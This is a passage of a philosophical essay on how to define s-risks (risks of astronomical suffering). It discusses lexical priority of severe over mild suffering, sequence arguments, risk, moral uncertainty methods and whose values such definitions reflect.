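We can put numbers on Rozas's example of a happy universe full of very mild discomfort. Suppose a galaxy has 10^30 contented beings, each of whom has a slight headache for ten minutes and no other suffering. If an hour of agony is as bad as some fixed number of hours of headache, we can convert all the suffering on Earth so far into headache-hours. Suppose the result is 10^20. The galaxy contains about 1.7 × 10^29 headache-hours, more than a billion times as much, so it easily passes a threshold based on the sum of all suffering, mild or severe.

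Whether a definition of s-risks needs the word "severe" depends on whether enough mild suffering can be as bad as severe suffering. People who think it can will think the word excludes an enormous evil, which is mild suffering on a vast scale. Others believe that no number of slight headaches could be as bad as the famines and torture in Earth's history. They will think that a definition without the word would class a nearly perfect galaxy as a catastrophe if enough of its inhabitants had slight headaches.

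### Strong, weak and lexical priority

In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) use a choice between holidays to illustrate how goods usually trade off. Someone may prefer a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would choose Copenhagen if offered enough extra days there. Aggregative utilitarians think suffering works the same way, so enough headaches would outweigh any torture.

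Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe two ways in which some suffering could be worse than any amount of milder suffering. They start with goods. One good is strongly superior to another if one unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is weakly superior if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other. The same distinction applies to bads. Torture has strong priority over headaches if one year of torture is worse than any number of headaches. It has only weak priority if enough headaches could outweigh one year of torture, but no number of them could outweigh a million years.

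Lexical priority is stricter still. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. We compare the amounts of torture in two outcomes, and consider the headaches only if those amounts are equal. (Knutsson uses "lexicality" for every kind of superiority, but expects that Rabinowicz would reserve it for this one.) A severity threshold adds the claim that priority begins at a certain intensity. All suffering above that intensity has priority over all suffering below it, while ordinary trade-offs apply within each group.

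Strong priority doesn't require torture to be infinitely bad. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show this with a deliberately artificial example about goods, which also works for bads. In it, each additional case of the same kind adds half as much as the one before, so the total for each kind approaches a limit.

| Kind of suffering | One case | Two cases | Three cases | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
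| Moderate | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One severe case is worse than any number of mild ones, because its badness is 5 and the total badness of mild cases cannot exceed 4. Yet three moderate cases are worse than one severe case, and three mild cases are worse than one moderate case.

The ceilings conflict with an attractive principle called independence. For bad things, it implies that replacing part of an outcome with something at least as bad leaves the whole at least as bad. But replacing each of two severe cases with three moderate ones, which are together at least as bad as one severe case, lowers the total disvalue from 7.5 to about 5.9.

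Independence rules out merely weak priority. Suppose a thousand headaches are at least as bad as one case of torture. We can then replace a million cases of torture, one by one, with a thousand headaches each. By independence, no replacement makes things less bad, so a billion headaches are at least as bad as a million cases of torture. Therefore, if torture has priority over headaches at all, a single case must be worse than any number of headaches. Karsten Klint Jensen proved this in 2008 using a two-way form of independence, and Cato (2026) shows in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that the one-way form used here is enough.

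### Nine small steps

The best-known objection to all these kinds of priority is the sequence argument. Suppose suffering has ten levels of intensity, from a slight headache at level 1 to the worst torture at level 10. Level 9 is only slightly milder than level 10, and most people would say that a thousand people suffering at level 9 is worse than one person suffering at level 10. A million people at level 8 seems worse still, and so on down to 10^27 people at level 1. If each step makes things worse, 10^27 slight headaches are worse than one case of the worst torture.

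Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes Stuart Rachels's version, which is about a single life. It begins with one year of excruciating agony. Each step makes the pain slightly less intense but a hundred times as long, and the last outcome is 10^50 years of mild pain.

The argument assumes that each step makes things worse, that "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C), and that every comparison is simply true or false. Philosophers have questioned all three assumptions.

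### Giving up transitivity

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, argues that such sequences give us reason to doubt transitivity. According to the review of his book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he agrees that it would be worse for fifty people to have a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold, but he also finds the individual steps plausible. One way to keep both judgements is to accept what he calls the Essentially Comparative View, on which the factors that matter for an outcome can depend on what we compare it with. For example, the number of people affected might matter a great deal when we compare levels 10 and 9, but hardly at all when we compare levels 10 and 1.

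This would make the parallel definition unusable for such cases, since no set of numbers can represent a circular ranking. Rejecting transitivity may not solve the problem either, since Knutsson points out that some sequence arguments don't use it. He cites Jacob Nebel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017), which discusses a sequence in which the pain merely doubles in length at each step, until it lasts 2^25 (about 34 million) years.

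### Denying a step

Defenders of priority can instead deny that every step makes things worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that they must, assuming transitivity and that we can compare every pair of outcomes. If having enough people at level 10 is worse than having any number at level 1, then for some pair of neighbouring levels, having enough people at the higher level is worse than having any number at the lower one. But it seems arbitrary to give level 6, say, priority over level 5 when the two feel almost the same.

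The example with ceilings makes this less strange. The argument is right that a thousand moderate cases are worse than one severe case. But a million mild cases are not worse than a thousand moderate ones, because both groups are already close to their ceilings, which are 4 for mild cases and 6 for moderate ones. Perhaps the steps seem right because we picture a few people at one level and many at the next. By level 6, the sequence has reached a trillion people, and our intuitions about a thousand times more may be unreliable.

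If we assume independence, we can't appeal to the ceilings, and somewhere in the sequence one person's suffering at one level must outweigh any number of people's suffering at the next. This is much harder to believe. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, replies that critics make such views look worse than they are by defining the threshold by an external stimulus, such as the temperature of a hot object. He prefers to define it by how bad the experience feels. A tiny increase in temperature might then make a large difference to the person, for instance when pain becomes unbearable. This reply helps if felt intensity really jumps, but critics can build the sequence from levels of felt intensity from the start.

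A page from the Center for Reducing Suffering offers a different reply, that a sharp priority can coexist with a gradual change. For example, no number of perfectly neutral experiences is as bad as one very slightly unpleasant experience, although the difference between them is tiny. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because neutral experiences contain no badness to add up, whereas an experience at level 5 is already bad. A defender of thresholds still has to explain why no number of bad experiences can be as bad as one that is slightly worse.

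People also disagree about whether to trust the intuition that torture outweighs any number of headaches. We tend to ignore scale, and nobody can picture 10^27 headaches, so perhaps we underestimate how bad they would be. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, counters that we may neglect intensity as well. Someone comfortable enough to read about torture probably can't picture how bad it is either. If both biases exist, the intuition could be wrong in either direction.

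### Degrees of truth

*Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson, 2021) drops the assumption that each comparison is either true or false. In many-valued logic, a sentence can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, when a balding man loses a hair, it may become very slightly truer that he is bald. Similarly, it may be 0.9 true that one outcome is at least as bad as another.

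Suppose that each of the nine steps in the sequence is true to degree 0.9. Under a strong form of transitivity, the conclusion is at least as true as the least true step, so it is at least 0.9 true that 10^27 headaches are as bad as one case of torture. Under a weaker form, each step's shortfall of 0.1 adds up, so the nine steps guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 0.1 true.

Knutsson examines ten forms of transitivity. He tentatively concludes that almost all the forms that make the sequence argument valid are intuitively problematic, though a few moderately strong ones may be acceptable. Using a weak form, he constructs a sequence of three bads in which it is 0.7 true that the worst has weak priority over the mildest, but only 0.5 true that each bad has priority over the next milder one. Some intermediate forms allow a smaller drop. With one of them, if the worst bad in a similar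 sequence has priority over the mildest to degree 0.99, priority between neighbouring bads must hold to degree 0.9, which may still be too high to be believable. He leaves open how far this figure could fall in a longer sequence.

### From headaches to happiness

A claim about severe and mild suffering can also affect how suffering weighs against happiness. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives the conclusion that some number of tortured lives cannot be outweighed by any number of happy lives. The derivation has two main premises. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives barely not worth living. The second is that enough lives barely not worth living can outweigh any population of happy lives.

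Mogensen also assumes transitivity, completeness (we can compare any two populations) and separability (people who are the same in both populations don't affect the comparison). Separability works like independence, so a single tortured life must be worse than any number of barely bad ones. For any number of blissful lives, enough barely bad lives would outweigh them. One tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives, so it also outweighs all the blissful ones.

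Mogensen calls this conclusion lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. He doesn't endorse it, and thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable, since the future will almost certainly contain at least one such life. It also leaves no room for disagreement about Gloor's future in which 99% of people are very happy. If the other 1% suffer badly enough, that future can't be better than an empty one, whatever exchange rate we use between happiness and suffering.

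Mogensen shows that even if we reject completeness, some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would still outweigh any amount of happiness. Some estimates put the expected number of future people at 10^28. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives would stay under ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life were below one in 10^18. Rejecting separability would make the value of creating new people depend on how well people in the past lived, such as the ancient Egyptians.

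One could instead accept, as classical utilitarians do, that enough barely bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Or one could hold that some lives are so good that no number of barely bad lives outweighs them. Mogensen notes that this could greatly affect how we judge the present world. Nearly all animals are small and short-lived, and there may be 10,000 trillion ants alone. If their lives are slightly bad, and enough slightly bad lives can outweigh anything, the world may already be bad overall.

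In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Magnus Vinding disputes this supposed drawback. Mogensen's conclusion concerns only how tortured lives weigh against happy ones, so a person can accept it and still think that killing, rights violations or the frustration of people's wish to survive are comparably bad. Such a person might consider violent extinction terrible but not extinction that happened because everyone chose not to have children. Vinding adds that humanity might abolish suffering, or prevent more suffering among wild animals than humans cause. Temporary extinction could also increase suffering if sentient life later re-emerged in a worse form.

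These points show that the conclusion doesn't settle whether extinction is desirable. But the moral points help only people who give death or frustrated preferences a weight comparable to torture's, and the empirical points depend on what humanity will do. Vinding also questions the intuition that Mogensen's objection relies on, that peaceful extinction would be bad at all.

Mogensen and Vinding also disagree about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a blissful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Mogensen thinks readers reject the bargain because it wrongs the child, not because no happiness could outweigh her suffering. When he imagines that she lives far away and that helping her would mean destroying the city, he no longer thinks she must be rescued. Vinding replies that her suffering is mild compared with the worst possible, and that destroying a city involves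 other bad things. He would rather ask whether to create both the city and the child from nothing.

Defining s-risks in terms of gross disvalue can avoid most of this dispute, because someone can judge torture worse than any number of headaches without deciding what suffering could be outweighed by happiness.

### Tiny chances of extreme suffering

Suppose that we must choose between giving a billion people a mild headache for certain and running a one in 10^15 chance of causing a single case of extreme suffering. If extreme suffering is as bad as 10^12 headaches, the chance is as bad as a thousandth of a headache, and we should take the chance. If extreme suffering has lexical priority, we should choose the billion headaches.

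Almost any act might have some chance of leading to extreme suffering. Even driving to a pharmacy for headache tablets could cause a horrific accident. If preventing extreme suffering always took priority, mild suffering would practically never affect a decision, because two options hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of extreme suffering. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers two ways to avoid this result. If priority applies only when the extreme suffering is certain, it will almost never apply. If it applies only when the probability exceeds some cut-off, risks that are each small enough to be allowed can add up to one that is forbidden.

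Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and two new medicines would each relieve an enormous number of headaches, each with an independent 0.8 in a million chance of causing a case of extreme suffering. We may introduce either one, whether or not we introduce the other. But introducing both creates a risk of about 1.6 in a million, which exceeds the cut-off, so it is forbidden however many headaches the medicines would relieve. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith made this kind of objection to absolute moral prohibitions in 2006, and Huemer extends it to theories of value. He finds it hard to deny that if each of two acts is permissible regardless of the other, doing both is permissible.

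One reply is to apply the cut-off to the whole series of acts. Huemer tests this on criminal trials, supposing it is absolutely wrong to punish an innocent person when the risk exceeds 1%. A court might convict only when the chance of innocence is 0.001%, which seems more than careful enough. But after a million such convictions, it will probably have punished about ten innocent people, so applying the cut-off to the whole series would forbid the entire system. If we count only each person's own acts, jurors would need different standards of proof depending on the trials they had sat on before.

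Another reply is to apply the cut-off separately to each potential victim. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war, with a limit of 10% on the risk to any innocent person. Under this rule, he may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but he may let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it. A million innocent people will certainly die, but the rule allows this because each resident's risk is only 10%. The same rule would permit the torture of a randomly chosen tenth of a galaxy's inhabitants.

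Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give extreme suffering a very large but finite weight. Others think lexical views remain workable. Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that they can give satisfactory guidance if we add further tools from decision theory. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses lexical values to represent severe environmental harms.

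Mogensen describes a more flexible ordering from Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance*. On this view, a difference in what matters most decides the comparison by itself only if it exceeds some minimum. If we apply this to expected amounts of suffering, we no longer have to accept a billion headaches to avoid a one in 10^15 chance of torture, because neither option is worse. But combined risks remain a problem. If the minimum is one expected case of torture, two acts that each add 0.6 expected cases may be permissible separately, even though doing both is worse than doing neither.

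A view with ceilings doesn't need a separate rule for risk, because it gives each outcome a single finite number. In the earlier table, one severe case has a disvalue of 5, so a one in 10^15 chance of it has an expected disvalue of 5 × 10^−15, which even one certain mild case outweighs. If the chance rises above 80%, the expected disvalue exceeds 4, the ceiling for mild cases, so no number of them can outweigh it. The drawback is that relieving half of a vast number of headaches would reduce disvalue by almost nothing, because the disvalue of the other half would still be close to the ceiling.

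### Expected disvalue as a list

If severe suffering has lexical priority over milder suffering, we need a list to represent the disvalue of a future, because a single number can't. The first entry is the expected amount of severe suffering, and the second is the expected amount of milder suffering. We compare two futures by their first entries and use the second entries only to break ties. With ten levels of suffering, each with priority over the one below, the list would have ten entries.

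There is no obvious way to divide one list by another, so the parallel definition needs a change. The natural change is to calculate an event's share of the first entry alone, and to use the second entry only if the expected total for the first is zero. Suppose we expect the future to hold 100 cases of severe suffering and 10^20 headaches. One almost certain event would account for 60 of the severe cases, and another for 90% of the headaches. On the lexical view, the first event's share is 60% and the second's is zero. If each case of severe suffering were instead as bad as a million headaches, the shares would be about 6 × 10^−13 and 90%.

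A relative threshold therefore still works, but it can give strange results when the expected amount of severe suffering is tiny. Suppose the future will contain 10^20 headaches and nothing worse, except that an event with a probability of one in 10^15 would cause one person severe suffering. The first entry, the expected number of cases of severe suffering, is then 10^−15. The event would add one case, which is 10^15 times the expected number, so it counts as a suffering catastrophe even though it harms only one person. Someone with a lexical view should also require severe suffering on an astronomical scale, as the absolute definitions do. Those definitions fit a lexical view well if they use only the severe suffering in Earth's past as the benchmark.

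### With or without "severe"

A definition can drop the word "severe" and add up all suffering, keep the word, or leave the question to each user's theory of disvalue. The table shows the result of each option for the galaxy of headaches, assuming we also expect some severe suffering elsewhere.

| Definition | Additive view | Lexical view | View with ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total suffering | Included | Included, against the user's own view | Included, perhaps against the user's own view |
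| Severe suffering only | Excluded, against the user's own view | Excluded | Excluded, perhaps against the user's own view |
| User's own disvalue | Included if its share is large enough | Excluded | Depends on the ceiling and on how bad the rest is |

The severity clause thus suits lexical views and overrides additive ones. But using it doesn't commit anyone to lexical priority. A classical utilitarian can reserve "s-risk" for severe suffering and still believe that enough headaches would be worse, just as a doctor can specialise in cancer without denying that other diseases kill more people.

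The clause also needs a line between severe and milder suffering, which can have awkward results in the sequence argument. If the line falls between levels 5 and 4, then 10^15 people at level 5 may count while 10^18 people at level 4 do not, although most people would judge the larger group to be worse off overall. Leaving the line vague makes this less jarring, but people will then disagree about intermediate cases.

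If users apply their own theories of value, they don't have to agree on a threshold, and those with a lexical theory can exclude the headaches even if the definition doesn't. But this brings back the misunderstandings caused by leaving "disvalue" open.

The best argument for the severity clause is that, without it, a relative definition might also exclude extreme suffering that is outweighed by a vast number of mild harms. Suppose an almost certain event would put ten billion people in torment for life, in a future that will also contain 10^30 slight headaches. Even if one such life is as bad as 10^12 headaches, the event accounts for only about a hundred-millionth of the total suffering, so on an additive scale it is not an s-risk. The severity clause excludes the headaches from the comparison, so the ten billion lives make up nearly all the suffering that counts.

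## How can people with rival theories share one definition?

A classical utilitarian and someone with a lexical view can agree on every fact about the galaxy of headaches and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. The same goes for hedonists and desire theorists, and for anyone else who defines "disvalue" differently. Despite their different verdicts, they can share the term in at least four ways.

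### Four rules

Under a relative rule, people call an event an s-risk only according to a particular theory, such as hedonism or some desire theory. Under a permissive rule, an event is an s-risk if it is one according to any plausible theory. Under a strict rule, it has to be one according to all of them. Under a weighted rule, each theory has a weight, and an event is an s-risk if the theories on which it is one have more than half of the total weight. The weights could be one person's credences, meaning how likely that person thinks each theory is to be true, or the share of people who support each theory.

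The table applies these rules to events that would lead to Torment, Thwarted Hopes, Happy Servitude and Empty Machines. It assumes that five theories are plausible: hedonism (with a weight of 35%), a desire theory (30%), an objective-list theory (25%), tranquilism (9%), and a theory like Umbrello and Sorgner's, on which machines can suffer without consciousness (1%). It also assumes that this last theory otherwise agrees with hedonism, that the desire theory covers only conscious beings, and that the slaves want only to obey. Each future is large enough to be an s-risk on any theory on which it is bad at all.

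| Future | Relative rule: an s-risk according to | Permissive rule | Strict rule | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torment (pain) | All five theories | Yes | Yes | Yes (100%) |
| Thwarted Hopes (hidden frustration) | Desire theory, objective-list theory | Yes | No | Yes (55%) |
| Happy Servitude (contented slavery) | Objective-list theory | Yes | No | No (25%) |
| Empty Machines (nonconscious functioning) | Nonconscious suffering | Yes | No | No (1%) |

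Under the relative rule, a hedonist can agree that Happy Servitude is an s-risk according to the objective-list theory, since this is only a claim about what that theory implies. The rule works well in a discussion between people who know each other's views. But a charity that wants to prevent s-risks would still have to choose which theory to use.

Under the permissive rule, Empty Machines is an s-risk because of a theory with only 1% of the weight. The word "plausible" should exclude odd theories, but people disagree about which ones are odd. The rule can also classify both an event and its opposite as s-risks. Suppose a government must decide whether to torture a trillion murderers. Some retributivists would find it terrible to let them off, and most other people would find it terrible to torture them. If both views are plausible, the government faces an s-risk whatever it does, so the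 term no longer helps anyone decide what to avoid.

The strict rule has the opposite fault. Torment qualifies only because no theory on the list excludes it. If we add Taurek's view that numbers don't make an outcome worse, scale can't make anything an s-risk, and the category is empty. Adding a theory can only shrink the strict category and enlarge the permissive one, so under either rule the meaning of "s-risk" may change whenever someone new joins the discussion.

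### Stakes as well as votes

In this simple form, the weighted rule ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with Kira, who can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She is morally uncertain, meaning she could know all the facts and still not know what she ought to do. She has 40% credence in a form of utilitarianism that covers only humans, 30% in one that also covers animals such as pigs but not clams, 10% in one that covers all animals, and 20% in an absolute rule against eating pork.

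If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she will order the pie. If she chooses the dish that is most likely to be permissible, she will order the linguine, which she thinks is 50% likely to be permissible. But the curry seems a better choice than either, because she gives up only a little pleasure and avoids everything that would be seriously wrong on any of the four theories.

The weighted rule in the table resembles Kira's reasoning about the linguine. It shows that Thwarted Hopes is an s-risk on theories with 55% of the weight, but not how bad it is on those theories. Thwarted Hopes could be barely bad enough to qualify or far worse than Torment.

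The best-known way to include the stakes is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend as the default approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. We multiply its choiceworthiness on each theory by our credence in that theory and add up the results. This is the same calculation as expected value, with rival theories in place of possible outcomes. A better weighted rule for s-risks would therefore average disvalue over theories as well as outcomes, but it would need a unit that all the theories share.

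### No common unit

According to *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*, two theories are comparable if there is a consistent and non-arbitrary "exchange rate" between their units. Some theories have no units. A Kantian, for example, may think lying is worse than not lying, but not by any particular amount. Even if a theory has units, we can multiply all its numbers by a thousand without changing which options are better or how the differences between them compare.

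A comparison that two theories agree on may not give a fixed exchange rate between their units of value. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian measures the value of a life by the square root of its length. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one could perhaps serve as a common unit. If the women are both 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 units to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 unit to the prioritarian, so the exchange rate is nine to one. If they are both 64, saving one is still worth 9 units to the utilitarian but only √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so the rate is about seventeen to one.

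Choosing a rate arbitrarily can settle the outcome in advance. MacAskill and colleagues consider someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average welfare. If we assume the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, the total view will prevail in almost every real decision about population, because the real world has billions of people. If we assume they agree in a world with 10^100 people, the average view will prevail. The choice of rate matters a great deal for s-risks, which typically involve enormous populations. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that proposed methods for handling moral uncertainty tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh its rivals once we assume a large future population.

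Expected choiceworthiness can also be fanatical, meaning that a theory with very high stakes can decide the result even if it is very unlikely. Newberry and Ord's example is a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human. Suppose the theory of nonconscious suffering has only 1% of the weight but implies that each machine in Empty Machines is a thousand times as badly off as a mind in Torment. Empty Machines would then be about ten times as bad as Torment in expectation. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, therefore warns against drawing practical conclusions directly from moral uncertainty, partly because people can reasonably compare the same theories in different ways.

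### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues suggest a principle of "equal say" for theories with no common unit. If we have equal credence in two theories, they should have equal influence on our decisions. Ted Lockhart had earlier tried to give theories equal say by treating the best options on every theory as equally good and the worst as equally bad.

MacAskill and colleagues object to Lockhart's method with a case in which a murderer comes to Sophie's door and she can save her family by lying. She has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is about as wrong as anything can be. Lockhart's method makes a lie as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were one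 in a hundred million.

They prefer to rescale the theories so that each has the same variance, the average squared distance of the options from their mean. Suppose the only options are the four futures, and that on hedonism Torment has 100 units of disvalue and the others have none. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 43, so Torment is 2.3 standard deviations worse than the rest. If Torment and Thwarted Hopes each have 100 units on the desire theory, its standard deviation is 50, and each is only 2 standard deviations worse than the other two. On Sophie's absolutism, nearly all options are at one extreme or the other, so its variance is large for its range, and rescaling shrinks its stakes relative to those of utilitarianism.

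Variance normalisation is less suitable for defining s-risks than for making choices. MacAskill and colleagues don't claim that it shows how bad things really are on one theory compared with another. They also tentatively prefer to calculate the variance over only the options available in a given decision. An event could then stop being an s-risk because somebody thought of another option. And since the method depends only on differences between options, it can show which option is worst but not whether that option is bad.

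How we divide up the options also matters, as it did when a thousand small disasters could count as one large one. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories both have a variance of 54 over four options, but splitting one option into two that are morally alike changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. They solve this by giving every option a size and having the two new options share the size of the original.

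### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) informally suggested a method with no exchange rate, which he called "a kind of metaphor", and Newberry and Ord develop it. We imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, so the table's weights would give us 35 hedonists, 30 desire theorists, 25 objective-list theorists, 9 tranquilists and one delegate for nonconscious suffering. They bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Since they think even a small party might win, the others have a reason to offer it something. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, a rule Newberry and Ord add to prevent a very unpopular option from winning by luck.

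Kira's parliament would probably order the curry. A parliament with a budget for preventing terrible futures could reach a similar compromise without anyone having to say how many hours of pain are as bad as a year of slavery. Hedonists lose nothing if Happy Servitude never happens, so they might vote for some work against it in return for more work against Torment.

However, the votes can form a cycle. With three parties of equal size, option A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. If the delegates settle each question separately, they may also make a series of decisions that is worse on every theory than some other series. A single vote on everything at once would avoid this, but nobody could work out the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, approach the parliamentary idea through bargaining theory, the mathematical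 study of how parties with different aims reach agreements. In any version, though, the parliament decides what to do. The delegates could vote on what counts as an s-risk, but some of their votes would depend on what they had received in exchange rather than on how bad they thought the event was.

### Each theory's own total

The parallel definition avoids much of this difficulty because it compares the disvalue an event would add with the expected disvalue of the future, both measured by the same theory. Suppose a hedonist expects the future to contain 1,000 units of pain, and an event would add 600. A desire theorist expects 50,000 units of frustrated desire, and the same event would add 5,000. The shares are 60% and 10%. If the threshold α is 50%, the event is an s-risk according to hedonism but not according to the desire theory, and we don't need to know how much frustration is as bad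 as a unit of pain. The relative, permissive and strict rules can all use these results. A Kantian who only ranks options still can't calculate a share, since that requires amounts.

We can also average the shares. With 60% credence in hedonism and 40% in the desire theory, the average is 40%. But this brings back an exchange rate, because it treats the hedonist's 1,000 units as equal to the desire theorist's 50,000. Averaging is another way to treat the theories equally, and it does so by assuming that the future is equally bad on all of them.

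Using the same threshold for every theory involves a milder version of that assumption. Someone might think that only the loss of great art is bad in itself, and expect exactly two equally good museums to burn down in the whole of the future. On this theory, a fire at one of them accounts for half of all expected disvalue, so it is a suffering catastrophe if α is 50%. But if a hedonist expects even worse events elsewhere, an event that fills a galaxy with pain might account for only 40% of the disvalue they expect, which is below the threshold.

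A single threshold also makes s-risks harder to identify under theories with many basic bads. For a hedonist, an event that causes all future pain might account for 100% of expected disvalue. For a pluralist who recognises ten separate bads and expects equal disvalue from each, the same event accounts for only 10%. At a threshold of 50%, this pluralist would hardly ever find an s-risk. We could lower the threshold for pluralists, but deciding how far would require some idea of how serious an s-risk on one theory should be compared with an s-risk on another.

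Requiring an astronomical scale as well would at least exclude the museum fire. Each person can use their own theory to compare the event with everything bad that has happened on Earth so far, and one fire isn't vastly worse than all the losses of art in history. This comparison needs no exchange rate either, although people would again have to decide whether "vastly" should mean the same multiple for everyone.

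### Agreeing for different reasons

People often cooperate without comparing their theories. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asks how a society can be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. He proposes an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same principles of justice for their own reasons. He contrasts this with a truce, which lasts only until one side is strong enough to break it. Rawls requires agreement only from people with reasonable views, which helps with the problem of the single dissenter but leaves open who counts as reasonable.

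The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) how people can agree on a particular result without settling the deeper theory. For instance, they may all want to protect an endangered species, some because they believe we have duties to nature, and others because the species keeps an ecosystem stable or might yield a medicine.

The Center for Reducing Suffering and others who work on s-risks claim that consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all support efforts to prevent s-risks. A consequentialist would cite the size of the harm. A deontologist, who judges acts partly by duties and rights, could cite a duty not to expose others to extreme suffering without their consent. A virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do, could say that indifference to so many victims would be callous.

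The claim is convincing for Torment, as long as preventing it sacrifices nothing else of value, but less convincing as a claim about priorities. A deontologist may think that our duty not to cause suffering is much stronger than our duty to prevent it, and so care far more about a disaster that humans cause than about one that would happen anyway on a distant planet.

Gloor makes a more practical case in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He favours targeted solutions, which remove the suffering from a future and leave its happiness intact, and extends this idea into a portfolio of work for people who are unsure of their values or want to cooperate with others. Most of the portfolio should be valuable on both upside-focused and downside-focused views, and it should rarely harm one side unless the other gains much more. His examples include international cooperation,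 better decision-making in institutions, concern for nonhuman minds and careful work on AI safety. People can support this portfolio without a common measure of disvalue, though they need a rough sense of who gains more when their aims conflict.

### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp are suspicious of definitions that claim to suit everyone. They argue that defining existential risk by the loss of value ties the whole field to the values of one group, people who accept total utilitarianism, hope that technology will transform human beings, and believe that the far future matters most. They doubt that many people share this outlook, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism. They also point out that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

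Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition refers only to "expected value", so it looks more neutral than Bostrom's. But Cremer and Kemp think that people in the field still interpret "value" through the same vision of the future, and that the vague wording makes this harder to notice. Bostrom at least states his values openly, so readers can reject them. Cremer and Kemp also complain that nobody has specified how large or how likely a loss must be.

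Part of this criticism doesn't apply to s-risks, because definitions that count only severe suffering don't require any vision of a good future. A farmer who wants no new technology can object to Torment as strongly as anyone. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest that describing dystopias most theories of value would reject may be an easier first step than agreeing on humanity's potential, and Torment seems to be such a dystopia.

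The parallel definition is more exposed, because it borrows its form from Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Its users may say "disvalue" and mean suffering, or choose a threshold that suits the disasters they already worry about. Even the definitions limited to suffering reflect contested choices, since they give weight to beings who don't exist yet and writers usually apply them to animals and digital minds as well as humans. Many of these definitions come from people connected with two small research groups, which is a reason to state the choices openly, as people must do under the relative rule when they name the theory they are using. The choices may still be right, and Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct.

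Cremer and Kemp also want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. A weighted rule could use the results to weight each theory in proportion to its public support. But the likely victims of s-risks, such as future beings and animals, can't take part. If most citizens gave animals little weight, a planet full of starving wildlife might not count as an s-risk, however much the animals suffered.

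### The same concept, different priorities

Sunstein describes a second kind of incomplete agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about cases. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for example, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Similarly, if each user decides what counts as "disvalue", people may agree that s-risks are terrible but disagree about which futures are s-risks. A definition limited to severe suffering is better because people can agree on which futures it covers, though they may still disagree about what to do.

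Human extinction is the clearest example. Gloor estimates a roughly 80–93% chance that a catastrophe from nuclear or biological weapons would only delay space settlement. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make settlement perhaps 10–20% more likely. People with an upside-focused view would see this as an enormous benefit, but it also makes astronomical suffering more likely, and Gloor tentatively doubts that greater stability would make up for that on a downside-focused view. Two people could agree on every s-risk in his scenarios and still disagree about whether preventing these catastrophes makes the future better or worse.

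Some people reply that anyone who is unsure should first ensure that humanity survives, because our descendants will be wiser and can decide for themselves whether to settle space. Gloor thinks this argument has some force but is often overrated. Descendants who reflect carefully and act on their conclusions would probably avoid most s-risks anyway. The worst futures are more likely if things go wrong before such people gain control, or if they never do.

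He recommends a fair compromise. People with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction, and can accept work to reduce it. In return, people who make the settlement of space more likely should put some effort into preventing the suffering it might bring.
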